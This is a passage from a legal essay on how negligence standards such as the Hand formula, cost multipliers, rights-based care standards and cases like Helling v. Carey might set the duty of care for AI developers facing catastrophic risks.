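It is unclear which factor would apply to an AI catastrophe. A 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a tiny risk to each member of the public, which suggests a factor of 2. But HSE also tells companies to consider how extensive and severe a major accident would be, and says the factor can rise with these risks.

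UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) quotes a similar idea from *Edwards*, that cost should receive less weight as the risk grows. Geistfeld's work supports this when one person faces a high risk. In one of his examples, someone who would accept $100 to bear a 1-in-10,000 risk might want $250 to bear twice that risk. His reasoning doesn't justify a higher factor when many people each face a tiny risk, as in most AI catastrophes. A factor that rose only because more people might die would count severity twice.

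Two other features of the British rule could matter more to an AI developer than the size of k. First, the company has to prove gross disproportion, whereas in America the plaintiff has to prove breach. If the evidence about the risk were evenly balanced, the developer would win in America and lose under the British rule. Second, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ignores whether a company can afford a safety measure, so a small developer would have to meet the same standard as a large one.

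SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and came before the 1974 act that HSE now enforces. This makes the case a doubtful guide to British criminal law but a closer match for an American tort suit. But the widow relied on a statute that put the burden on the mine owner, and an American plaintiff claiming ordinary negligence would have no such statute. The plaintiff might not need one, since Geistfeld thinks the vague instructions given to American jurors leave them free to give safety extra weight.

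The British test has critics in the UK. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, reports that a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended a more proportionate approach.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government agreed that regulation had become too cautious. It cited, for example, guidance that sets a public radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts for nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and intended to finalize any changes by the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment that found significant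 progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations by September, with some work on defining risk more than 90 days late.

### Precautions that cause harm

A larger k leads companies to take more precautions, and some precautions hurt people. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, argues that courts usually overlook this because they compare the expected harm only with the defendant's own costs. He gives the example of a bus driver who could slow from fifty miles an hour to thirty. Slowing down would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected harm, so the ordinary formula requires it. But the passengers are doctors and nurses on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival would cost patients $480. The full cost of slowing down is therefore $530, more than the $500 benefit.

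A few courts have counted such effects. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a power cable fell on a telephone line in a storm and caused a noise so loud that it injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the power company should have hung wire baskets where the lines crossed. New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled for the company, because the baskets might have left live cables dangling over the street, where they could electrocute people. In *Boykin v. Louisiana Transit Co.* (1998), a pedestrian hit on a highway complained that the traffic light gave people too little time to cross. Louisiana's Supreme Court accepted that longer red lights would have stopped more cars and led to more collisions.

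Perry says a court can either add the harm a precaution causes to B or subtract it from the harm the precaution averts, because the arithmetic comes out the same, but this isn't true with a multiplier. Suppose k is 2 in the bus example. If the court adds the patients' $480 to the driver's $50, the total is $530, which is less than twice the pedestrians' $500, so the driver has to slow down. If it subtracts the $480 from the $500 instead, the net benefit is $20. Twice that is $40, which is less than the driver's $50, so he may keep his speed.

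Perry prefers to add the harm to B, but that would be unfair if k were above 1, because the pedestrians' lives would then count for more than the patients'. A court that uses a multiplier should apply it to threatened lives on both sides, but not to lost profits.

This matters for AI because a precaution against one catastrophe might make another more likely. Withholding a model that finds software flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from the people who defend hospitals and power grids. Suppose that withholding it would lower the risk of one $200 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points and raise the risk of another by 0.06. If the court weighted both equally, no value of k could justify withholding the model. If it applied a k of 2 only to the first, it would count $200 million in benefits against $120 million in harm, and might require a precaution that made people less safe.

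Developers could abuse this argument, since almost any delay might let a less careful rival get ahead. Perry would count only side effects that the defendant could reasonably foresee, partly because courts can't rely on speculation. A driver who knows nothing about his passengers doesn't have to consider that one of them might miss a relative's last words. A developer who relies on the danger from a rival should likewise have to show what the rival was building and why the delay would have helped it. Plaintiffs have to produce evidence of the catastrophe they fear, so it would be unfair to accept the developer's prediction with less evidence.

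Expensive precautions can also lead to more deaths by using up money that would have saved more people elsewhere. With a k of 10, a company may have to spend $142 million for each death it expects to avert. If the money would otherwise have bought safety at $14.2 million per death, the rule saves one person instead of ten. This objection is weak when the money would have gone to shareholders. It is stronger when safeguards compete for the same few engineers, because a team that works on a marginal filter for a year can't use that time to test for something worse.

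Perry thinks harmful precautions are a bigger problem under strict liability than under negligence. A strictly liable developer pays for the damage its model does, but usually not for the damage its precautions do to others, so it has a reason to be too cautious. A negligence court can consider both kinds of harm when it decides what reasonable care required.

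## Rights-based standards of reasonable care

A multiplier makes deaths count for more, but small burdens on a great many people can still outweigh them. Some lawyers and philosophers object to adding up such burdens at all. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, Keating (2003) adapts an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a technician helping to broadcast a television show to a billion people. The only way to save the technician's life is to interrupt the show for half an hour.

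Suppose each viewer would pay two cents to keep watching, and a life is worth $13 million (slightly less than the Department of Transportation's figure for 2025). Together, the viewers' enjoyment is worth $20 million, so simply adding up costs and benefits favors letting the technician die. Keating replies that no number of disappointed viewers can outweigh a death. He would stop the show even to spare the technician half an hour of excruciating pain. He does think numbers matter when the harms are comparable, such as death and quadriplegia.

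The objection also depends on who bears the risk and who gains from it. A car buyer who declines an optional safety feature risks her own life to save her own money, but the technician would die for other people's entertainment. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, argues that cost-benefit analysis overlooks this difference because it treats a population's gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. Consent also matters. Wright reports a common belief that it is unjust to expose people, merely for your own benefit, to a substantial risk they have not accepted, even if your expected gain exceeds their expected loss. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no chance to accept or refuse the risk.

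### Safe and feasible precautions

Keating finds two standards in American law that require more care than the Hand formula. The stricter one, the "safe-level" standard, requires the removal of all significant risk of serious harm, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for instance, requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from pesticide residues on food, and an extra safety margin for infants and children.

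He sees the same standard in a Wisconsin lawsuit, *Green v. Smith & Nephew*. A hospital worker who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves per shift developed a severe allergy and then asthma. Between 5% and 17% of American health care workers had the allergy, according to her evidence, but doctors had not known about it when she acquired it. She would probably have lost under a cost-benefit test, because discovering the danger earlier would have been very expensive or impossible. She won because people who wear protective gloves reasonably expect that the gloves won't make them seriously ill. (Her claim was that the product was defective, so she did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.)

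The second standard, feasibility, requires a company to reduce significant risks as far as it can without crippling the activity that creates them. The Clean Air Act uses this standard for hazardous pollutants, and federal law uses it for workplace hazards such as cotton dust, which had given an estimated 35,000 current and retired workers the most disabling grade of brown lung disease. Keating thinks people apply something similar to rescues, since nobody calculates whether trapped miners' lives are worth the cost of drilling before trying to save them.

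Keating keeps the ordinary balancing for harms that money can repair. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock. Saving the ship was sensible, and its owner could pay for the dock afterwards. Money cannot compensate the dead, so Keating thinks potential victims must be treated fairly before the accident, through extra care. Geistfeld bases his multiplier of two on the same fact. By this reasoning, the Hand formula would suit an AI failure that destroyed only property, but only if the developer could pay for the damage. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has $5 billion and might cause $200 billion in damage, so it could not pay in full.

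Suppose the developer's model threatened lives and the risks were a hundred times smaller than Ramakrishnan assumes. The Hand formula would then require only the $10 million safety regime. The feasibility standard would require the $200 million regime if the risk was still significant, because the developer could buy it and stay in business. Under the safe-level standard, the developer couldn't release the model if a significant risk remained after it had bought every available safety measure.

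The feasibility standard can also be too lenient, because it lets an activity continue, however dangerous, if nobody can make it safer without ending it. Keating defends this only where losing the activity would itself be a harm comparable to death or devastating injury. He thinks losing petroleum might be such a harm today, but that pesticides should have to meet the stricter standard, because a somewhat larger harvest is a luxury in a country with plenty of food. In practice, the feasibility standard presumes that any activity that flourishes in a market is important enough. He admits this is a weakness, since Black workers' lack of good alternatives under apartheid allowed dangerous diamond mines to flourish.

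A court applying his ideas to AI would have to decide whether advanced models are more like petroleum or pesticides. In that comparison, a developer could count the lives its model might save if the model could speed up the search for cures, but only money and convenience if it mainly made office work quicker.

### How judges decide without the formula

Many of Keating's examples come from statutes. Wright argues that judges in negligence cases also look at who endangers whom and for whose benefit, and that they don't apply the formula the way economists describe. Some of his evidence comes from Hand himself. In *In re Lee Transit Corp.* (1930), a deckhand lost his foot while trying to slow barges that were heading for a pier too fast. Hand held that the man was not at fault because he was protecting his employer's property, though he conceded that a volunteer who took the same risk might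 have been. A simple comparison of risks and benefits could not explain this difference, since the danger and the property were the same in either case.

In 1949, Hand's court heard another case, *Burns Bros. v. Long Island Rail Road Co.*, in which a float for carrying railroad cars had broken loose with nobody aboard, much as the *Anna C* had. The court held that the float's owner had not been negligent. A judge who had joined the *Carroll Towing* opinion wrote the decision, yet it did not weigh the risks against the cost of an attendant. Wright considers the facts of the two cases almost identical. A defender of the formula could answer that barges had living quarters and floats did not, so keeping someone aboard a float would have cost more.

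Wright would replace the Hand formula with several standards for different relationships. Under the strictest, people who endanger others for their own gain may not create any significant, foreseeable risk that those others have not accepted, whatever it would cost to avoid. An AI developer held to this standard could not defend itself by pointing to lost revenue. But *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs* (Simons, 2008) finds little legal authority for this rule. Wright's evidence that judges seldom make the formula's calculation is therefore stronger than his evidence that they follow his alternative.

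A developer would also try to escape the strictest standard by arguing that its model serves the public. Wright has a separate standard for socially essential activities such as driving a fire engine, but even under that standard he would not allow substantial risks to bystanders. Simons finds this unrealistic, because a fire engine hurrying to a fire is bound to endanger people.

### Comparing people one at a time

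A less drastic proposal keeps B, P and L but changes whose burdens and losses a court compares. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, imagines a corporation with 100 shareholders that could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of a $10,000 loss to a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, so under the ordinary formula the corporation may leave the risk in place. But Atiq thinks the resident should win, because the precaution would cost each shareholder only $10.01, while without it the resident bears the entire expected loss.

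His method ranks the people who would pay for the precaution by how much each would pay, and the people in danger by how much each can expect to lose. The court compares the person at the top of each list. If their figures differ by more than a tolerance, E, the side with the larger figure wins. Otherwise, the court treats them as tied and compares the next two people. If every pair is tied, it compares the two lists' totals in the usual way.

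If E is $500, the resident wins, because $1,000 exceeds $10.01 by about $990. If E is $1,000, the resident and each shareholder tie, and the corporation wins on the totals. Atiq doesn't fix a value for E, but suggests it could rise with the difference between the totals, so that a court would tolerate more inequality between individuals when more was at stake overall.

Atiq defends the method as a way to be impartial. He thinks a shareholder called Khaled would probably favor the precaution if he had to choose a policy before learning whether he would be a shareholder or the resident. But if Khaled had an equal chance of being any of the 101 people and cared only about his average loss, as Atiq assumes in his examples, he would narrowly reject the precaution, because it would cost him $9.91 on average and save him $9.90. The argument works only if Khaled particularly dreads the large loss.

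### The Pinto and the lighters

Atiq thinks his method explains two well-known cases. In the early 1970s Ford sold the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and explode when another car hit it from behind. Ford had opposed a federal rule that would have required all manufacturers to correct this kind of hazard. It calculated that the changes would cost $11 per car, or $137 million in total, and would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. At $200,000 per death and $67,000 per burn, it put the total benefit at $49.5 million. (The figures Atiq lists come to only $121 million and $48 million, so Ford's totals presumably included other items.) A jury nevertheless awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*

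On Ford's figures, the average expected loss was about $4.40 per car, well below the $11 cost. Atiq argues that a court should look at the buyer with the most to lose, who might be a child with a long life ahead. If that person's life is worth $1 million, the expected loss rises to $17.50, and it would be higher still for someone who drove a lot. Buyers and shareholders would have shared the cost.

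The argument depends heavily on the $1 million figure. If every life were worth that much, the changes would have prevented over $190 million in harm, and the ordinary formula would have required them too. If buyers paid the whole $11, Atiq would compare what each buyer gained or lost overall. The buyer in his calculation would gain $6.50, while one who hardly drove would lose almost $11. His conclusion would then depend on some buyers facing much more than the average risk, which seems likely. Jurors' anger at seeing such a calculation at all may also have contributed to the verdict.

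In *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai*, Maria Calles argued that a manufacturer should have made its lighters childproof. She cited evidence that childproofing would cost manufacturers $50 million, add one to five cents to the cost of each lighter, and prevent $205 million to $270 million in damage. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find negligence, and the parties settled.

Atiq thinks the cost per lighter was crucial because it showed how little each buyer would pay. He estimates the average expected loss at $60 per person, but doesn't explain why he assumes 5 million people were at risk. At five cents per lighter, $50 million would cover a billion lighters, so the average expected loss was at most 27 cents per lighter. That is still more than five times the cost, and a household with small children would have faced a much larger expected loss. But comparing total costs and losses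 gives the same answer here as comparing those of individuals, so the decision can't show which comparison persuaded the court.

### A million deaths among eight billion people

Atiq's method helps victims when a few people face a large risk, but it can hurt them when a catastrophe threatens everyone slightly. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing one million of the world's eight billion people. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 800 million. At $13 million per life, each person's expected loss is 1.6 cents. The expected loss across everyone is $130 million, or ten deaths.

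Suppose a $100 million precaution would remove this risk, and a million shareholders would pay $100 each. The table compares this case with the lone resident, extinction and another of Atiq's examples, in which a woman could spend $10,000 to spare 1,000,001 customers a 1% chance of a $1 papercut from the envelopes she sells. The table assumes a tolerance (E) of $20.

| Case | Total cost and total expected loss | Highest cost and expected loss for one person | Required by adding up? | Required by comparing individuals? |
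|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone resident | $1,001 and $1,000 | $10.01 and $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Sharp envelopes | $10,000 and $10,000.01 | $10,000 and 1 cent | Yes | No |
| AI kills one million people | $100 million and $130 million | $100 and 1.6 cents | Yes | No |
| AI kills everyone | $100 million and $1.04 trillion | $100 and $130 | Yes | Yes |

The million deaths get the same result as the papercuts, because multiplying by the probability reduces each person's possible death to a very small sum. Even a victim with a thousand times the average risk would have an expected loss of only $16. However, Atiq intends the method mainly for cases in which fundamental rights are not at stake, and a court might well consider mass death outside its scope. A tolerance above $100 would also make every pair a tie, and the developer would then have to buy the precaution because of the totals.

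The verdict would still depend on who owned the company. If one founder owned a tenth of it, that founder would bear $10 million of the cost, and a tolerance of $100 would no longer produce a tie. It seems wrong for potential victims to receive less protection because the company has a dominant owner. Atiq notes that a proper comparison would allow for differences in wealth. Although $10 million may matter little to a billionaire, it would still matter more than 1.6 cents does to almost anyone.

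Keating's standards could also fail to cover this catastrophe, because they apply only to significant risks. Each person's 1-in-800-million chance of dying is close to the one-in-a-billion risk from a glass of water that Justice Stevens considered plainly insignificant. Keating also has in mind large industries such as cotton milling, which are certain to injure somebody, whereas the AI model in this example will almost certainly injure nobody. His standards would apply more easily if a court asked whether an average of ten deaths was significant, but that would mean adding up risks across people.

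### When everyone would die

Extinction is different because each person's chance of dying equals the probability of the catastrophe, P. If P is 1 in 100,000, everyone has an expected loss of $130, eight thousand times as much as in the previous example. Because the shareholders would die too, each would gain $130 worth of safety by paying $100 for the precaution, so even they should want it. A rights-based view can readily accept a precaution that benefits everyone who pays for it.

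Comparing individuals' losses one by one can still require much less care than adding them up. If the tolerance is very small, each shareholder's $100 cost outweighs anyone's expected loss once P falls below 1 in 130,000. The Hand formula would require the same $100 million precaution until P fell below about 1 in a billion. A founder who had to pay $10 million would have more at stake than anyone else unless P was above 77%.

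Atiq can avoid that last result, which is absurd, by letting the tolerance vary. Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, Simons's review of Atiq's article, with Atiq's reply, discusses how far it could vary. Simons worries that one extraordinarily vulnerable person, such as a car passenger with a rare disorder that made sudden braking fatal, could force everyone else to take very expensive precautions. Atiq answers that the tolerance can rise when protecting that person would cost society a great deal. The same adjustment would help in the extinction case, where the totals differ by more than $1 trillion. For a catastrophe, though, the method gives a sensible answer only if the totals largely control it, and Atiq warns that making the tolerance too sensitive to the totals would defeat the purpose of comparing individuals.

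Simons also points out that many cheap precautions can together make a complex product unaffordable. An AI developer could face a separate lawsuit over each missing safeguard, each of which would have cost a user only a few cents. Atiq accepts this and suggests that companies might be responsible only for the most glaring and feasible improvements.

### Whether rights would forbid ordinary life

A rights theorist could refuse to multiply each death by its probability, and Scanlon gives a reason to refuse. Suppose a government chose a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments that would benefit everyone else. A tiny chance of selection for each citizen doesn't seem to make the experiments acceptable. A court that reasoned this way would compare what a victim of the AI catastrophe would actually suffer with what a shareholder would pay. Death is far worse than losing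 $100, so the developer would have to take the precaution.

But the same reasoning would forbid much of ordinary life. Simons gives the example of speed limits. Limits of 55 miles an hour or more predictably lead to deaths, some of them of pedestrians, and the main benefit to everyone else is a quicker journey. Yet hardly anyone thinks people should have to drive very slowly. Scanlon concedes that his approach seems to rule out fast driving and construction projects if their only justification is many small benefits.

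Keating answers that rights protect people only against significant risks. Insignificant risks of death are so common that removing all of them would severely restrict everyone's freedom to act, which would be a greater harm than the risks themselves. This argument is enough to permit the risk from a glass of water but not the risk from driving, since an American's lifetime chance of dying on the road is around one in a hundred. To permit driving, Keating also needs his claim that giving up an important activity can be as serious as the injuries it causes. That claim is plausible for driving as a whole but less plausible for driving the last few miles an hour faster, which adds only a little convenience.

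Simons thinks neither side can be entirely right, and defends trade-offs with limits. One of his suggestions is to ask whether the people in danger also benefit from the activity. In his example, a bus driver called Louise wonders whether she may drive a little faster when the bus is nearly empty. Simons thinks the number of passengers shouldn't matter much, because each one shares the risk and arrives sooner. Another driver, Marla, passes a crowd of pedestrians after a parade. They gain nothing from her speed, so she should drive more slowly than she would for a few people, even though the danger to each pedestrian is the same.

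Marla's case is a good argument against considering only the risk to each individual, and most people threatened by an AI catastrophe are more like her pedestrians than like Louise's passengers. A developer would reply that nearly everyone may benefit from AI eventually. Simons warns that this reply can justify too much, because almost anyone might someday benefit from some risky activity. Even when people do benefit from an activity, that isn't always enough to justify putting them at risk. In a variation on the broadcast example, keeping the show on air will make one randomly chosen viewer's television explode. Continuing seems wrong even though every viewer enjoys the show.

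Simons thinks the danger to each individual sometimes matters more than the total danger. In one of his examples, an ambulance carrying two patients can speed past two pedestrians who would each have a 50% chance of dying, or past twelve who would each have a 10% chance. The second route kills slightly more people on average (1.2 instead of 1.0), but Simons prefers it because it doesn't put anyone in as much danger. He expects this to matter in negligence cases only when the risk to an individual is substantial, perhaps 5% or more. A chance of 1 in 800 million is far below that, so his view gives a court little reason to ignore the total.

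Another way to limit trade-offs is to respect individual rights until the consequences become bad enough. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his strict view of rights, has an exception for catastrophes. People usually invoke this kind of exception to justify violating rights to prevent a disaster, and a developer might invoke it if its model could stop a pandemic. But the victims of an AI catastrophe could also use it to argue that a million possible deaths should count together even though each person's risk is tiny. Simons notes that any threshold low enough to permit everyday risks would have to be far below the level of a catastrophe, so a million deaths would presumably exceed it easily. The court would still have to ask how likely those deaths were and what it would have cost to prevent them.

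## Helling v. Carey and other precautions imposed by courts

Judges have sometimes required a precaution against a very small risk without first settling how to weigh many people's burdens against one person's injury. The best-known American example is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a test that would have been pointless for nearly all patients of the same age.

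Barbara Helling first saw the doctors in 1959 because she was nearsighted, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she kept coming back with irritated eyes, which they blamed on the lenses. In October 1968 one of them, Thomas Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma. In this disease, fluid drains poorly from the eye, and the rising pressure slowly destroys the optic nerve, often with few symptoms until the damage is permanent. Helling, then 32, had lost almost all her peripheral vision, and her central vision had shrunk to an area about 5 degrees high and 10 degrees wide. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

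Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Carey testified that at most about 1 in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of older people. The jury found for the doctors, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, and ordered a trial on damages only.

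The court gave its reasons in about a page. The test was simple, relatively inexpensive and harmless, and the court had "no doubt" that it would detect the disease. The court acknowledged that a risk of 1 in 25,000 might look minimal, but said that Helling was that one person and was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. The doctors could not have known in advance which patient she would be. The court never multiplied the probability by anything, gave no price for the test and no value for sight, and did not cite *Carroll Towing*, although *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* (Bursztajn, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) describes its reasoning as a mathematical approach to negligence.

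### The tugs without radios

The court relied instead on an opinion that Hand wrote fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and Hand concluded that the tugs would have taken shelter if their crews had heard the forecasts. The tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them, although a reliable set cost little. Hand still held the owner liable. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but that a "whole calling" may be slow to adopt new devices, and courts "must in the end say what is required".

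A developer who skipped a safeguard therefore can't win just by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

Doctors had usually been able to defeat negligence claims by showing that they followed their profession's customs. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, gives two reasons. Jurors can't easily judge medical technique, and courts assumed that doctors' customs come from concern for patients, while business customs often come from the pursuit of profit. Jurors can't easily judge AI developers' techniques either, but the developers are businesses, as tug owners were. The second reason is now weaker even for doctors. *Helling v. Carey Revisited* (2002) describes health plans that use financial incentives to make their physicians economize on care.

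### The arithmetic the court left out

Suppose the pressure test costs $20 at today's prices and works as well as the court believed. Testing 25,000 patients then costs $500,000 and finds one case. The Global Burden of Disease study, which rates the severity of illnesses internationally, treats a year of blindness as about 19% as bad as a year lost to death. At $14.2 million per life, sight would be worth about $2.7 million. Each $20 test then averts an expected loss of $106, so a doctor who skips it is clearly negligent. William Schwartz and Neil Komesar did a calculation of this kind in 1978. Given how they set up the choice, they found the court's decision consistent with the Hand formula, according to Bursztajn and colleagues.

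The pressure test is less reliable than the judges thought. Peizer cites eye specialists who pointed out that some people have high eye pressure without glaucoma, that others lose their sight at normal pressure, and that the instrument occasionally scratches the eye. A later survey in Baltimore found that, among people aged 40 and over, the usual cut-off caught about 47% of those with glaucoma and wrongly flagged about 7.6% of those without it.

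The table assumes the same accuracy for younger patients and a follow-up examination costing $150 for each false alarm.

| Assumption | Cost per patient | Chance of saving the patient's sight | Expected loss averted | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test is perfect and treatment always works | $20 | 1 in 25,000 | $106 | Yes |
| The test has the Baltimore accuracy and treatment always works | $31 | 1 in 53,000 | $50 | Yes |
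| The same, but treatment works half the time | $31 | 1 in 106,000 | $25 | No |

At the Baltimore accuracy, doctors would have to test 53,000 patients to find one case, at a cost of about $1.7 million, and would frighten about 4,000 healthy people. The test is still worth doing if treatment saves the sight of at least 63% of the patients the test identifies. Whether to test therefore depends heavily on how well the test and the treatment work, which the court took for granted, as well as on the figure of 1 in 25,000.

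Two of the table's assumptions also favor testing. It assumes that every undetected case ends in blindness, though many people with glaucoma never go blind. It also counts only one test, when a patient would need several to be safe until 40. Later rounds would find fewer cases, because the first would already have caught many of the existing ones.

Published studies give little support for screening even older people, among whom glaucoma is at least 500 times as common. In Britain, Jennifer Burr and colleagues concluded in 2007 that screening the general population was not cost-effective at any age, although it might be for 50-year-olds in groups where 4% had the disease. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, found too little evidence to recommend for or against testing adults without symptoms. Given these findings, the Hand formula probably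 would not require the test for patients under 40. But the doctors in *Helling* had to act on what people knew in the 1960s, and nobody at the trial seems to have argued that the test was poor.

Other courts had excused doctors who took much larger risks. Peizer mentions a patient who developed hepatitis from a tuberculosis drug, a side effect with a probability of up to 1%, and a throat examination with a 0.75% chance of puncturing the esophagus. The first risk was up to 250 times the risk in *Helling*. All three decisions can be consistent with the Hand formula, although Peizer treats the comparison as a sign that *Helling* went too far. Avoiding the hepatitis would have meant withholding a drug from people with tuberculosis, so B was much higher than the price of an eye test.

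### Justice Utter's objection

All nine judges agreed that Helling should win, but three of them thought the majority had given the wrong reason. Justice Utter wrote that it made little sense for judges without medical training to call doctors unreasonable who had done everything their profession required. He thought the court was deciding which of two blameless parties should bear the loss. He considered this close to strict liability and would have said so openly, which would have spared the doctors any moral blame.

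Utter did not want doctors to pay for every bad result. He would have imposed liability when

- a simple, well-known and harmless test can detect the disease,
- the results are definitive,
- early treatment can stop the disease, and
- the damage is irreversible if nobody finds the disease for a long time.

He argued that a rule this precise would rarely produce an injustice, and that doctors could insure against it.

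Peizer objects that under strict liability, courts would struggle to decide which injuries deserve compensation, for instance when a doctor takes a calculated risk to prevent something worse. Utter's conditions mostly avoid this problem because they cover only missed tests. But a judge who has to decide whether a test is simple, harmless and definitive is already judging whether a doctor should have used it, which is much of the inquiry Utter wanted to avoid.

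Whether the rule is called negligence or strict liability still affects what doctors may do. Under strict liability, a doctor who thinks the tests cost more than the blindness they prevent can stop testing and compensate the rare patient who goes blind, without having done anything wrong. The same doctor would be negligent toward every untested patient under the majority's rule. An AI developer too small to pay for a catastrophe can't choose to compensate the victims instead of taking precautions.

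### The legislature's reply

Washington's doctors asked the state legislature to undo the decision. In 1975 the legislature passed a statute requiring a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". According to a committee report quoted by Peizer, the original bill would restore the law as it stood before *Helling*.

The court did not read the statute that way. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), Elisabeth Gates, 54, complained of blurred vision and gaps in her sight. Her eye pressure was borderline, and her severe nearsightedness doubled her risk of glaucoma. The doctor looked at her optic nerves without dilating her pupils and told her he had checked for glaucoma and found everything all right. She returned to the clinic twelve times over the next two years, but nobody dilated her pupils or tested her field of vision,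 although both procedures were simple, inexpensive and free of risk. She became functionally blind.

The jury found for the doctors, but the court ordered a new trial and held that *Helling* had survived the statute. It pointed out that the legislature had changed the bill's wording from care "practiced" by the profession to care "possessed" by it, which is a different standard because a profession can possess knowledge that it doesn't use.

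Gates had a much stronger case than Helling. She had symptoms, a suspicious test result and a known risk factor, so her own chance of having glaucoma was far above 1 in 25,000. She also claimed that the doctor should have told her about the high pressure and the other tests, and the court agreed that patients have a right to such information.

Utter wrote the court's opinion in *Harris v. Groth* (1983), which confirmed that doctors owe "reasonable prudence" even when their profession requires less. Barbara Harris was taking steroids for an inflamed eye. Steroids cause glaucoma in a small number of people, and two physicians testified that doctors should regularly check the eye pressure of anyone taking them, which her doctor had not done. Harris asked the judge to tell jurors to consider the risk of losing sight along with the cost, difficulty, risk and reliability of the tests. Her instruction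 would have been close to a verbal statement of the Hand formula. The trial judge refused to give it, the jury found for the doctor, and the Supreme Court let the result stand because the instruction was not properly framed.

*Harris* also held that non-physicians may testify as experts if otherwise qualified. A similar rule would help plaintiffs suing AI developers, since many people who study AI risk have never built a large model.

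Bursztajn and colleagues found that by 1984 courts outside Washington had not followed *Helling* in any sustained way. The decision may not have changed much inside Washington either. Jerry Wiley, a law professor at the University of Southern California, surveyed ophthalmologists for a study published in 1982 and found that many had been testing patients under 40 before the decision. If so, the experts at the trial were wrong about their profession's practice, and the court overruled a custom that many doctors didn't follow.

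Wiley's finding also weakens the fear that *Helling* would lead to widespread unnecessary testing. Peizer had warned of this because many other tests, from blood counts to electrocardiograms, are just as simple, cheap and safe. The warning still applies to a rule that would require any test with those qualities. If fifty such tests cost $31 each, giving them all to every patient would cost about $1,550 a visit. The Hand formula requires only the tests that prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

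Peizer also makes a comparison with railroad crossings that is more worrying for AI. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver at a crossing must stop, look and listen, and perhaps get out of the vehicle. Seven years later the court abandoned the rule because getting out could be useless or even dangerous. Justice Cardozo warned that judges must be especially cautious when there is "no background of experience out of which the standards have emerged". Judges have even less experience of AI safeguards than they had of railroad crossings.

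### The garage under the World Trade Center

The doctors in *Helling* knew about glaucoma but thought it too rare to test for. The Port Authority, the public agency that owned the World Trade Center, received a much more specific warning. In 1985 its own planning office reported that someone could drive a bomb into the public parking garage under the towers, leave by elevator and set it off later. The office recommended closing the garage to the public or, failing that, guarding the entrances and searching vehicles at random.

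The Port Authority kept the garage open, partly because closing it would have cost revenue and inconvenienced tenants. On February 26, 1993, terrorists detonated a van full of explosives in the garage, killing six people and injuring about a thousand. In 2005 a jury found the agency negligent and assigned 68% of the fault to it and 32% to the bombers.

The verdict is easier to defend for some precautions than for others. Suppose that closing the public garage would have cost $5 million a year, random searches would have cost $500,000, and a bombing would have caused $500 million in harm. Closing the garage is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a bombing by one percentage point, while the searches need to lower it by only a tenth of a point. But the bombers had hoped to topple one tower onto the other. If a successful attack could have killed 10,000 people, L was about $142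 billion, and closing the garage would have been worthwhile for a reduction of about 1 in 28,000. (The costs and the 10,000 deaths are invented.)

Neither precaution was as certain to work as the Helling court thought the eye test was. If the garage had been closed, the terrorists could have parked in the street, where the bomb would probably have done less damage to the towers but might have killed more people outside.

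New York's highest court threw out the judgment in 2011 by four votes to three. It held that the agency had acted as a government, not as an ordinary landlord, when it decided how to protect the site, and that the law protects such decisions even when they turn out badly. The majority did not hold that leaving the garage open was reasonable. A private AI company normally can't claim this immunity, so a written warning from its own staff could be as damaging as the 1985 report was at the trial.

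### Blood banks and AIDS

Nobody disputed the figure of 1 in 25,000 in *Helling*, but the risk that blood banks faced from AIDS was disputed. By January 1983, officials at the federal Centers for Disease Control suspected that transfusions were spreading the disease. No test for the virus existed until 1985, but most people with AIDS had also been exposed to hepatitis B, which blood banks could test for, so the officials suggested using that test to screen donors.

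The blood banks mostly refused. They had seen only a handful of suspicious cases, the test would have excluded many healthy donors, and their spokesmen put the risk from a transfusion at about one in a million. That estimate was far too low. AIDS takes years to appear after infection, so most infected people were not yet ill. An estimated 12,000 Americans caught the virus from transfusions before blood banks could test for it.

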